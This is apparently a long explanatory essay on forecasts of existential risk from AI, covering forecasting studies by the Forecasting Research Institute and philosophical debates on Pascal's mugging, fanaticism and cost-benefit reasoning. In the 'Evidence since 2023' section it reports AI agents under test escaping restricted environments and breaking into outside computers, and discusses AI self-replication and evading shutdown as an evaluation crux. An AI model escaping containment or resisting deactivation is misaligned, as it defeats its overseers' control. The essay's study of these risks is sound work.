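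The institute had hoped to learn from short-run accuracy whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The short-run scores are therefore not evidence that 0.38 per cent is a better estimate than 3 per cent, or the reverse. Forecasting skill could still matter, because with only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a moderate relation. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

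### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. The institute designed its next study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), partly to test such criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds.

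Twenty-two people took part in the study for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The organisers also chose eleven worried participants, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the worried participants, and others came from the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with an opponent, in which both had to summarise the other's position.

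| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released its model GPT-4, and politicians were starting to pay attention. Only one said they had changed their mind about the base rate, after learning more about how often other species died out when humans arrived.

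The figures of 0.12 and 20 per cent do not represent the views of superforecasters and AI experts in general, because the organisers picked people from opposite ends of the debate. The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over a large and prosperous population would not count.

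Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. When the researchers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other side had written. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the worried participants' argument that survival would require many things to go right. That argument has the same form as the sceptics' own argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

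### What the two sides expected

Both groups thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 per cent and the worried participants at 88 per cent. Such AI need not be superintelligent, and the groups disagreed much more sharply about what would follow it. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future and dominate them as thoroughly as humans now dominate other species. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought that machines would also need strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would still require people. The institute says that the gap between the sceptics' dates for the two developments needs more research.

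The two groups also disagreed about disasters that would leave many survivors. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1 per cent, while the other group's was 32 per cent. The sceptics' figure was roughly ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, because they thought killing everyone would be extremely hard.

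The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10, caused by AI through misuse, accident or conflicting goals. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the worried participants gave 40 per cent. If the sceptics' risk were spread equally over every year, the chance of such an outcome before 2100 would be about 2.7 per cent. This doesn't show that their 0.12 per cent was too low, because they may expect most of the danger to come later, and the wider set includes a miserable but populated world. But someone can give a very low figure for this century without thinking AI is safe, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

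Much of the remaining disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, they generally considered it more resilient to catastrophe. The worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

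One commenter on the institute's summary thought this difference might come from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain in several steps why it will occur. Another commenter agreed but did not think this helped the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. He also thought that people with good forecasting records would have changed their estimates more if the argument were strong. That is a reasonable point against anyone who claims catastrophe is nearly certain, but it has less force against an estimate of a few per cent, because the sceptics who stayed near 0.1 per cent were also relying on a judgment that nobody could check against a record of past forecasts.

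### The search for a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, looking mainly for questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. The researchers then refined the most promising ideas into four precise questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. A crux is useful only if it has a real chance of going either way and the answer would change people's estimates.

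One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time, is an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
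|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if they do not | 0.10% | 22.8% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

The reduction is small partly because a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent therefore cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of moving above 1 per cent. The median sceptic's figures fit this rule, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% is about 0.11 per cent.

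The average does not show how much a positive answer would matter. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, while the worried group's would barely change. The two estimates would still be 24 percentage points apart, but the worried group's would be 25 times the sceptic's instead of about 250 times. A tenfold rise might well change someone's decision about whether a precaution is worth taking.

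The answer would also be evidence about which group understands near-term AI better, but it could support the worried group much more strongly than the sceptics. If evaluators reach the conclusion, the worried group will have given that result 25 times as much probability as the sceptics did (25 per cent against 1). If they do not, the sceptics will have given that result only about 1.3 times as much probability as the worried group did (99 per cent against 75).

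For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Worried participants would lower their estimate to 6 per cent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own. Sceptics would raise theirs to 1 per cent if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reached 5 per cent. This deference could be sensible, since trusted colleagues who changed their minds would probably have learned something important. But if everyone waits for their colleagues to change their minds first, a group may respond slowly to evidence that all its members can see.

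Some familiar topics made no difference to the median person on either side. These included American economic growth averaging 4 per cent a year until 2030, a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, and AI producing scientific review articles and popular apps on its own. An economic boom could mean that AI is becoming powerful, but also that people have learned to make it useful and safe.

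All these conditional estimates are rough. The researchers asked the METR question twice with slightly different wording. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic's estimate rose to 1 per cent in the hour-long version but only to 0.25 per cent in the ten-minute version. The worried group's probability of a yes was 40 per cent in the hour-long version and 25 per cent in the ten-minute one.

### Evidence since 2023

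The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators found that AI agents could complete much longer tasks without help, which makes it easier to believe that a program could plan and carry out its own replication. AI companies also disclosed incidents in which agents under test got out of restricted environments and broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents are more relevant to the METR question, because a program trying to copy itself would need access to outside computers.

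They do not resolve the question, which stays open until the end of 2030. An evaluator would have to conclude that leading models can do all three things, including avoiding people who are trying to switch them off, and no evaluator appears to have announced this.

Partial evidence is hard to score because both sides can interpret it to suit their expectations. If a program escapes from a test environment, a worried person may see the behaviour that theory predicted, while a sceptic may see a badly designed test and a program doing what its training rewarded. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that people who think dangerous AI unlikely may expect any positive answer to be true only on a technicality. A sceptic can guard against this by deciding in advance how much a particular incident, such as an escape that engineers stop within a day, should change her estimate. But even the full demonstration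 would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1 per cent, so worried people should not expect incidents like these to raise sceptics' estimates to 20 per cent.

The institute's newer forecasts of catastrophe from AI are lower than those from its tournament. The median LEAP expert put the chance at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, whereas the tournament's AI experts put it at 12 per cent without assuming rapid progress. But the LEAP panel draws on a wider range of people, so the lower figures may not reflect a change of mind.

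### Recruitment and incentives

The tournament's experts were volunteers. The researchers advertised on blogs and Twitter and posted a call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3 per cent estimate for extinction therefore comes from 29 people who were unusually willing to spend months on these questions, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given a different answer.

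A cash prize for correctly predicting extinction could do little to encourage honest forecasts, since nobody would be alive to collect it. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest.

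The fifth of participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100. Their medians were 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar says this would be a reason to favour low estimates if reciprocal scores predict long-range accuracy, but nobody has established that they do. She also notes that superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, and they could predict each other's views well even if those views were wrong.

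The format of the question may also affect estimates. When the researchers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities and were probably less affected, but the researchers did not test them in the same way.

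### Superforecasters and the outside view

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall in the tournament, and the experts were closer on AI. These results weaken the argument in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum post, that everyone should revise their estimates because Philip Tetlock's earlier research found superforecasters significantly better than domain experts. The superforecasters' record also comes mainly from short-term questions. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting over 25 years beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some types of question, although the experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two.

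Not all skilled forecasters give low estimates. A commenter on the forum post mentions Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, whose 13 members gave a 25 per cent chance that AI with conflicting goals takes over by 2100. A takeover might not kill everyone, so this estimate is not directly comparable with the 0.38 per cent figure. Several of the worried participants in the 2023 study also had strong public records on short-run questions.

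Neither group kept to one method. The worried participants used a reference class when they compared AI with the arrival of humans among other large animals, and the sceptics reasoned about causes when they argued that an AI would struggle to reach people in remote places. The studies compare groups that differ in training, social circle and starting assumptions, so they cannot isolate the effect of the method. To do that, researchers would have to assign similar forecasters at random to use only base rates or only causal reasoning, on questions about AI that resolve within a few years. The result would show which method predicts AI progress better, but its bearing on extinction would remain uncertain.

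## When a probability is too small to act on

The sceptics in the 2023 study ended with a median probability of 0.12 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, even that probability would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths. Many people distrust this kind of multiplication because it seems to let anyone win an argument by naming a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

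### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named this problem and gave the first version of it. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless his victim pays him five dollars. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Hardly anyone would believe the stranger. But unless the chance that he is telling the truth is almost unimaginably small, the expected number of deaths from refusing is still so large that paying seems worthwhile.

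Yudkowsky explains that the usual formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. Writing 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols, so a mugger can increase the number of victims much faster than the probability of his story falls. Paying might also kill people, but this would offset the threat only if paying and refusing were exactly equally likely to kill them, since any difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he had no solution. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations literally would have no common sense to stop it.

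*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return ten times the money. Pascal gives him a one in 1,000 chance of keeping the promise. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money instead, Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the larger promise much less credible. The mugger then claims that he can magically grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has this power and would keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value of 100 days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

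Pascal lost to the mugger because he stated his probability before he heard the offer. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes a rule that would have protected him by giving any person only about a 1 in 10ⁿ chance of having power over 10ⁿ people. The mugger then gains nothing by claiming more victims, because the probability falls as fast as the number rises. Yudkowsky considered a similar penalty for hypotheses that need vast amounts of computing, and asked whether such a rule was true or merely convenient.

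The problem remains even if we reject claims of magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint. His argument relies only on plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

### The devil's tickets

Bostrom's Pascal accepts fanaticism, the view that for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is so large that that chance of getting it is better than the sure payoff. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this view recklessness and show that the alternatives are also unattractive.

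In one thought experiment, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999.

| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
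| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but a person who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. She has three ways to respond.

She can accept fanaticism and make every trade. If she values each year equally, each trade increases expected value, because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But suppose someone offers her a game with a one in two chance of 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on without end. Every prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite, so she would give up whatever she won to play again. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, such as eternal life in heaven, to every finite good, so she could care about anything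 else only if she were certain that heaven is impossible. Beckstead and Thomas show that problems like these follow from fanaticism under fairly weak assumptions, even without expected value theory.

She can be **timid** and refuse one of the trades, which means passing up a vastly larger payoff to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the organisers change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100, and 999 lives the other time. That is clearly an improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, which is another improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle.

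She could **give up transitivity**, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. She can then call every trade an improvement and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil can charge her a penny for each trade, and another penny to exchange the last ticket for the first. She will have paid 50,001 pennies to get back the ticket she started with, and he can repeat the process.

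Some philosophers think fanaticism is the least bad of these. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that people who reject it must turn down attractive trades and let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Christian Tarsney, according to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, prefers a middle position in which people who dislike fanaticism can leave some of their preferences incomplete, without committing to either taking or refusing such gambles.

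### Limits on value and on probability

People who choose timidity usually either cap the value an outcome can have or ignore probabilities below some threshold.

With bounded utility, each extra unit of a good adds less value, and the total never passes a ceiling. For example, the person with the ticket might value a number of years at years / (years + 100). One year is then worth about 0.01, a hundred years 0.5 and 100,000 years 0.999, and no number of years is worth 1. She would make five trades, which leave her with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. She would refuse the sixth however many years the devil offered, because the value she could still gain is too small to make up for another 0.1 per cent risk of death.

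A limit on value may be reasonable for one person's lifespan, but it is harder to defend for the lives of others. The main objection is that the value of helping people would then depend on how much good exists elsewhere. If enough happy people had lived in distant galaxies long ago, the world might be so close to the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. For catastrophes, the limit has to be a floor, beyond which more suffering hardly makes things worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a ceiling on good outcomes.

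The other approach is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. A person who ignores probabilities below one in a million can dismiss both the mugger and the devil's last ticket. The main objection is that the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. A 1 per cent risk per century is the same as a risk of about one in five billion per minute, so she would act on the risk when it is stated per century and ignore it when it is stated per minute. She could even ignore a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years by splitting it into millions of slightly different ways those years might go.

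Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into many similar ones then makes no difference. But the results are still strange close to the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

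Small chances also add up when they recur. Pruss (2022) points out that someone who lives forever and keeps refusing the same small chance of a gigantic benefit would almost surely miss out on infinite value. He suggests discarding unlikely outcomes when evaluating whole policies instead of single decisions. This makes sense for repeated choices, but it requires deciding which choices belong to one policy.

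Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that discounting tiny probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging without undermining the case for trying to improve the far future. Whether discounting would rule out work on AI risk depends on how small the probabilities are.

### One-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis (2022) argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people who put the risk from AI at one in 1,000 are mistaken when they say that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. A lower probability makes the work proportionally less valuable, he argues, but doesn't justify dismissing it outright. He suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, because people routinely take precautions against risks of that size and others consider this prudent.

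| Precaution | Lewis's rough figure for the risk or chance involved |
|---|---|
| Training pilots for engine failure | At most one fatal crash from this cause per million flights |
| Careful design and inspection of buildings | Perhaps one disaster per million structures a year, or fewer |
| Voting in an election with more than 10 million voters | Less than a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote |
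| Tracking asteroids | Between one in a million and one in 10 million per century for a "planet killer" |

Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, so most pilots can expect never to need their training for an engine failure just after take-off. A pilot who skipped a refresher course would probably come to no harm, but people don't regard the pilots who attend as victims of Pascal's mugging.

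Lewis also shows that the threshold depends on whether we count a single act or a lifetime of them. He estimates that a person in the UK who crosses a road without looking both ways has roughly an 8 in a million chance of injury. One such crossing a day for 80 years adds up to about a one in five chance. He therefore thinks a risk is ordinary if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

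Some of Lewis's examples support the point better than others. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a precaution that prevents one crash in a million flights will almost certainly save planes, but nobody gets millions of attempts at introducing superintelligence. Asteroid tracking and voting are closer comparisons, since the people involved may well never make a difference. Lewis accepts that some of these precautions may cost too much, but says we would find this out by comparing costs with benefits, not by ruling out small probabilities in principle.

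### The chance of making a difference

Some of Lewis's figures are probabilities of a disaster, while the voting figure is the probability that one person changes the result. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the second kind of probability is what matters. Thornley uses a story to respond to the common defence that AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging because the probability of doom is high.

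Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in N, where N is a huge number, but he reminds you that the toss will decide the fate of 10N people. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. But the chance that giving him your wallet would change the result is still tiny.

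The stranger's answer fails because giving him the wallet would almost certainly change nothing. Similarly, a 20 per cent risk from superintelligence doesn't show that any particular donation or career is worthwhile. Thornley's correction applies to low estimates too. If a catastrophe with a probability of one in 1,000 is much easier to prevent than one with a probability of one in five, a person could have a better chance of preventing the less likely one.

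Thornley nevertheless thinks most readers have a high enough chance of making a difference, because they are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads whose decisions matter. This shows that the chance is far above one in a bajillion, but the chance could still be small, because many other people are just as close and they can't all be decisive.

One reply to Thornley is that the mugger can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety can also do harm. Many people in the field believe some respected projects increase the danger, although they disagree about which ones. For example, a safety technique might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. A person must therefore subtract the chance that her action causes a catastrophe from the chance that it prevents one. If she cannot tell which is larger, the size of the stakes gives her no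 reason to act.

### One contributor or the whole programme

Suppose a research programme would reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. The programme then has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that equals 80,000 expected lives saved. If one contributor supplies a ten-thousandth of the programme's effect, her chance of preventing extinction is one in a billion, which equals 8 expected lives saved.

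The contributor's estimate of one in a billion is less extravagant than it sounds. If exactly one person were going to decide humanity's fate, and we knew nothing about who it was, each of us would have a one in 8 billion chance of being that person. Her estimate is only eight times as high, and her work on the problem makes her more likely than most people to be the one.

Even a small chance of causing harm can greatly reduce the programme's expected benefit or reverse it. The programme has a 10 in a million chance of preventing extinction. If it also has an 8 in a million chance of causing extinction, the net benefit falls to 16,000 expected lives for the programme and 1.6 for the contributor. If the chance of causing extinction is 12 in a million, the programme has an expected net loss of 16,000 lives and should not go ahead.

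A threshold of one in a million leads to contradictory advice here, even if the programme is harmless. The programme's chance of 10 in a million is above the threshold, so it should go ahead. But each of its 10,000 contributors has only a one in a billion chance, so each should ignore it and stay at home. Expected value gives the same answer for the programme and for each contributor, because 10,000 contributions worth 8 lives each add up to 80,000 lives.

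In a discussion of Thornley's post, one reader made the same point by changing the coin story. If a bajillion separate actions each add a one-in-a-bajillion chance of heaven, taking all of them makes heaven certain. Someone who rejects every action because its chance is tiny leaves everyone facing the original toss. Another reader noted that people who cite a high probability of doom are often discussing what society should do. A government has a much better chance of averting catastrophe than a single person, so a high risk is more relevant to its decision.

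Grouping actions works only if their effects add up. A million people who all give their wallets to the same mugger are no safer than one, because he is either telling all of them the truth or lying to all of them. The contributors' efforts could also fail together if the programme relies on a mistaken theory. The one in 100,000 figure includes that possibility, and recruiting more people would not remove it.

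Decision makers should evaluate the choice they control. A government chooses whether to fund the programme, so it should weigh the one in 100,000 chance against the full cost. A contributor chooses only whether to join, so she should ask what would happen without her. Her effect may be smaller than the average share of the programme's effect if someone equally good would take her place, or larger if she has a rare skill.

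She could also do good by giving to charity. In an example from a summary of Wilkinson's paper, a $2,000 donation is certain to prevent one death from malaria. At that price, $16,000 would save 8 lives, the same as the expected number from joining the programme. If joining would cost her much more than that, she should give the money to the charity instead, and she needs no special rule for small probabilities to conclude this.

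The comparison changes if she counts future people. Suppose humanity's survival would allow another 10¹⁶ people to live. Her one in a billion chance is then worth 10 million expected lives, and no malaria charity could match that. Even a chance a million times smaller would be worth ten expected lives. The argument for joining then begins to depend on fanaticism, and she has to decide whether she would accept the devil's later tickets. Someone who counts only the present population can avoid that question.

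### Probabilities with little behind them

Many sceptics who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging are really objecting to how the probability was reached, not to its size. They object to restricting people's freedom, or spending large sums, because of a number that somebody reached by reasoning alone. An airline's figure for engine failure comes from millions of hours of flight, whereas the 1 per cent, the thousandth and the ten-thousandth in the example are all guesses. Karnofsky's cluster thinking is also a reason to hesitate in such cases, as he points out in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*.

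He had given a mathematical version of this objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low can still mislead people who act on them. Suppose 100 projects are each worth exactly 1, and an analyst's estimates have errors in either direction with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 26 on average, and a donor who picks that project will be choosing it mostly because of the error in its estimate.

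Karnofsky's remedy is to start with a prior for how much good such actions usually do, then combine it with the new estimate according to how reliable each is. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If both the prior and the estimate's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, then

adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

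The variance is the square of the standard deviation. As in Kahneman and Tversky's correction for book sales, a less reliable estimate moves further towards the average. For a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 becomes:

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

For the mugger, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the claim. A claim of X then has an adjusted value of X / (X² + 1), which gets smaller as X grows. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Someone who instead allows a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless would still value a claim of a million at 100. Karnofsky thinks people often make rough deductions like this and believe they are being cautious when they are deducting far too little.

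In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but said that the normal curve was wrong for the mugger. A normal curve makes extreme values almost impossible, giving an action a chance of less than one in 10²³ of being ten standard deviations above the average. But even weak evidence of a huge benefit deserves attention under a prior in which one action in 1,000 is worth 10,000 and the rest are worth nothing. The average action is then worth 10. Evidence that is three times as likely for an exceptional action as for a worthless one raises the chance that an action is exceptional to about 0.3 per cent, and its expected value to about 30.

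The prior also depends on the choice of reference class, which Karnofsky admits people can dispute. For the contributor, the class could be all charitable work, all scientific research, or past efforts to make dangerous technologies safer. He trusts the formula less than his intuition that ungrounded estimates deserve little weight, and he thinks most real cases are too complicated for an explicit calculation.

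A rough calculation still shows how much the quality of the evidence could matter. Suppose the contributor believes that other uses of the same effort save one life on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the error in her estimate of 8 lives has a standard deviation of 8, the adjusted estimate is 1.4 lives. A standard deviation of 4 would give 2.4, and one of 2 would give 4.5. The largest of these errors is the most realistic, since she multiplied three guesses and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

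If her 1 per cent already combines an inside view with a base rate, she should not correct it again for the same doubts. Her other two figures, for what the programme can achieve and what she would add to it, probably still need correcting. Karnofsky's adjustment is therefore mainly an argument against confident claims that particular remedies will work. It has less force against someone who says the danger is real and we know little about how to reduce it.

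Better evidence would reduce the correction. A programme could test its methods on existing AI systems, ask outsiders to repeat the tests, and look at how often similar research has changed what companies do. If the three results agreed, the contributor could take her estimate more literally, even though her own chance of preventing a catastrophe would still be about one in a billion.

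## How much precaution a modest probability justifies

A government, unlike a single contributor, can seldom argue that its effect is too small to matter. It has to decide what to fund and what to forbid when nobody can tell whether the risk from superintelligence is one in 1,000 or one in ten.

### Big bang, low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted a slogan for this rule as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses other risks.

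His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the launch went ahead. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

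Price thinks a technology that might threaten everyone should meet a stricter standard, and he bases one on airline safety. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Even the most sceptical participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave a final estimate of one in a million, which is ten times this limit. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent is 12,000 times the limit.

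However, as with Lewis's road crossings, the risk adds up over a lifetime. Someone who takes ten flights a year for fifty years has about a one in 20,000 chance of a serious accident, a risk most people accept. Airlines became this safe only by investigating crashes. One in 10 million is therefore a reasonable threshold for looking into a danger, but few new technologies would have been that safe at the start.

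### Who has to prove what

Price concludes that people who want to set the concern aside carry a heavy burden of proof, even if they are experts in AI. He doubts that they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. He supports the heavy burden of proof with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department accepts many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is worse.

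The burden of proof falls on opposite sides in these examples. A doctor who wants to skip an extra medical test needs a good reason because the test is cheap, while a prosecutor has to prove the case because prison is a severe harm. By the same reasoning, someone who opposes any study of the danger from superintelligence needs strong evidence that it is safe, and someone who wants to ban a technology that might cure diseases needs strong evidence that the ban would help.

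The *Challenger* case also supports a weaker measure than a ban. The engineers asked for a delay because of the cold, so everyone knew it could end when the weather warmed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), polls found that 64 per cent of Americans want no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But scientists have not agreed on what would count as evidence of this, so the prohibition could last for decades. Price's principle justifies taking the warning seriously, and whether it justifies a particular restriction depends on how much danger the restriction removes and what people give up for it.

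### Counting only people alive today

Economists value safety measures by what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life and estimate it from surveys, sales of products such as smoke alarms, and the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

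Suppose a measure lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points for the roughly 340 million people in the United States. It would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, a benefit of $3.4 trillion if preventing each death is valued at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now sets that value at $14.2 million. This raises the benefit to $4.8 trillion, or $14,200 per person, without counting future generations or people in other countries.

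Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the difficult part. The measure has to remove a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, a tenth of a 1 per cent risk, or all of a 0.1 per cent risk. The official value of $14.2 million a life also comes from small risks and becomes unrealistic for large ones. At that value, removing a 10 per cent risk of death would be worth $1.42 million to each person, which is more than most people could ever pay.

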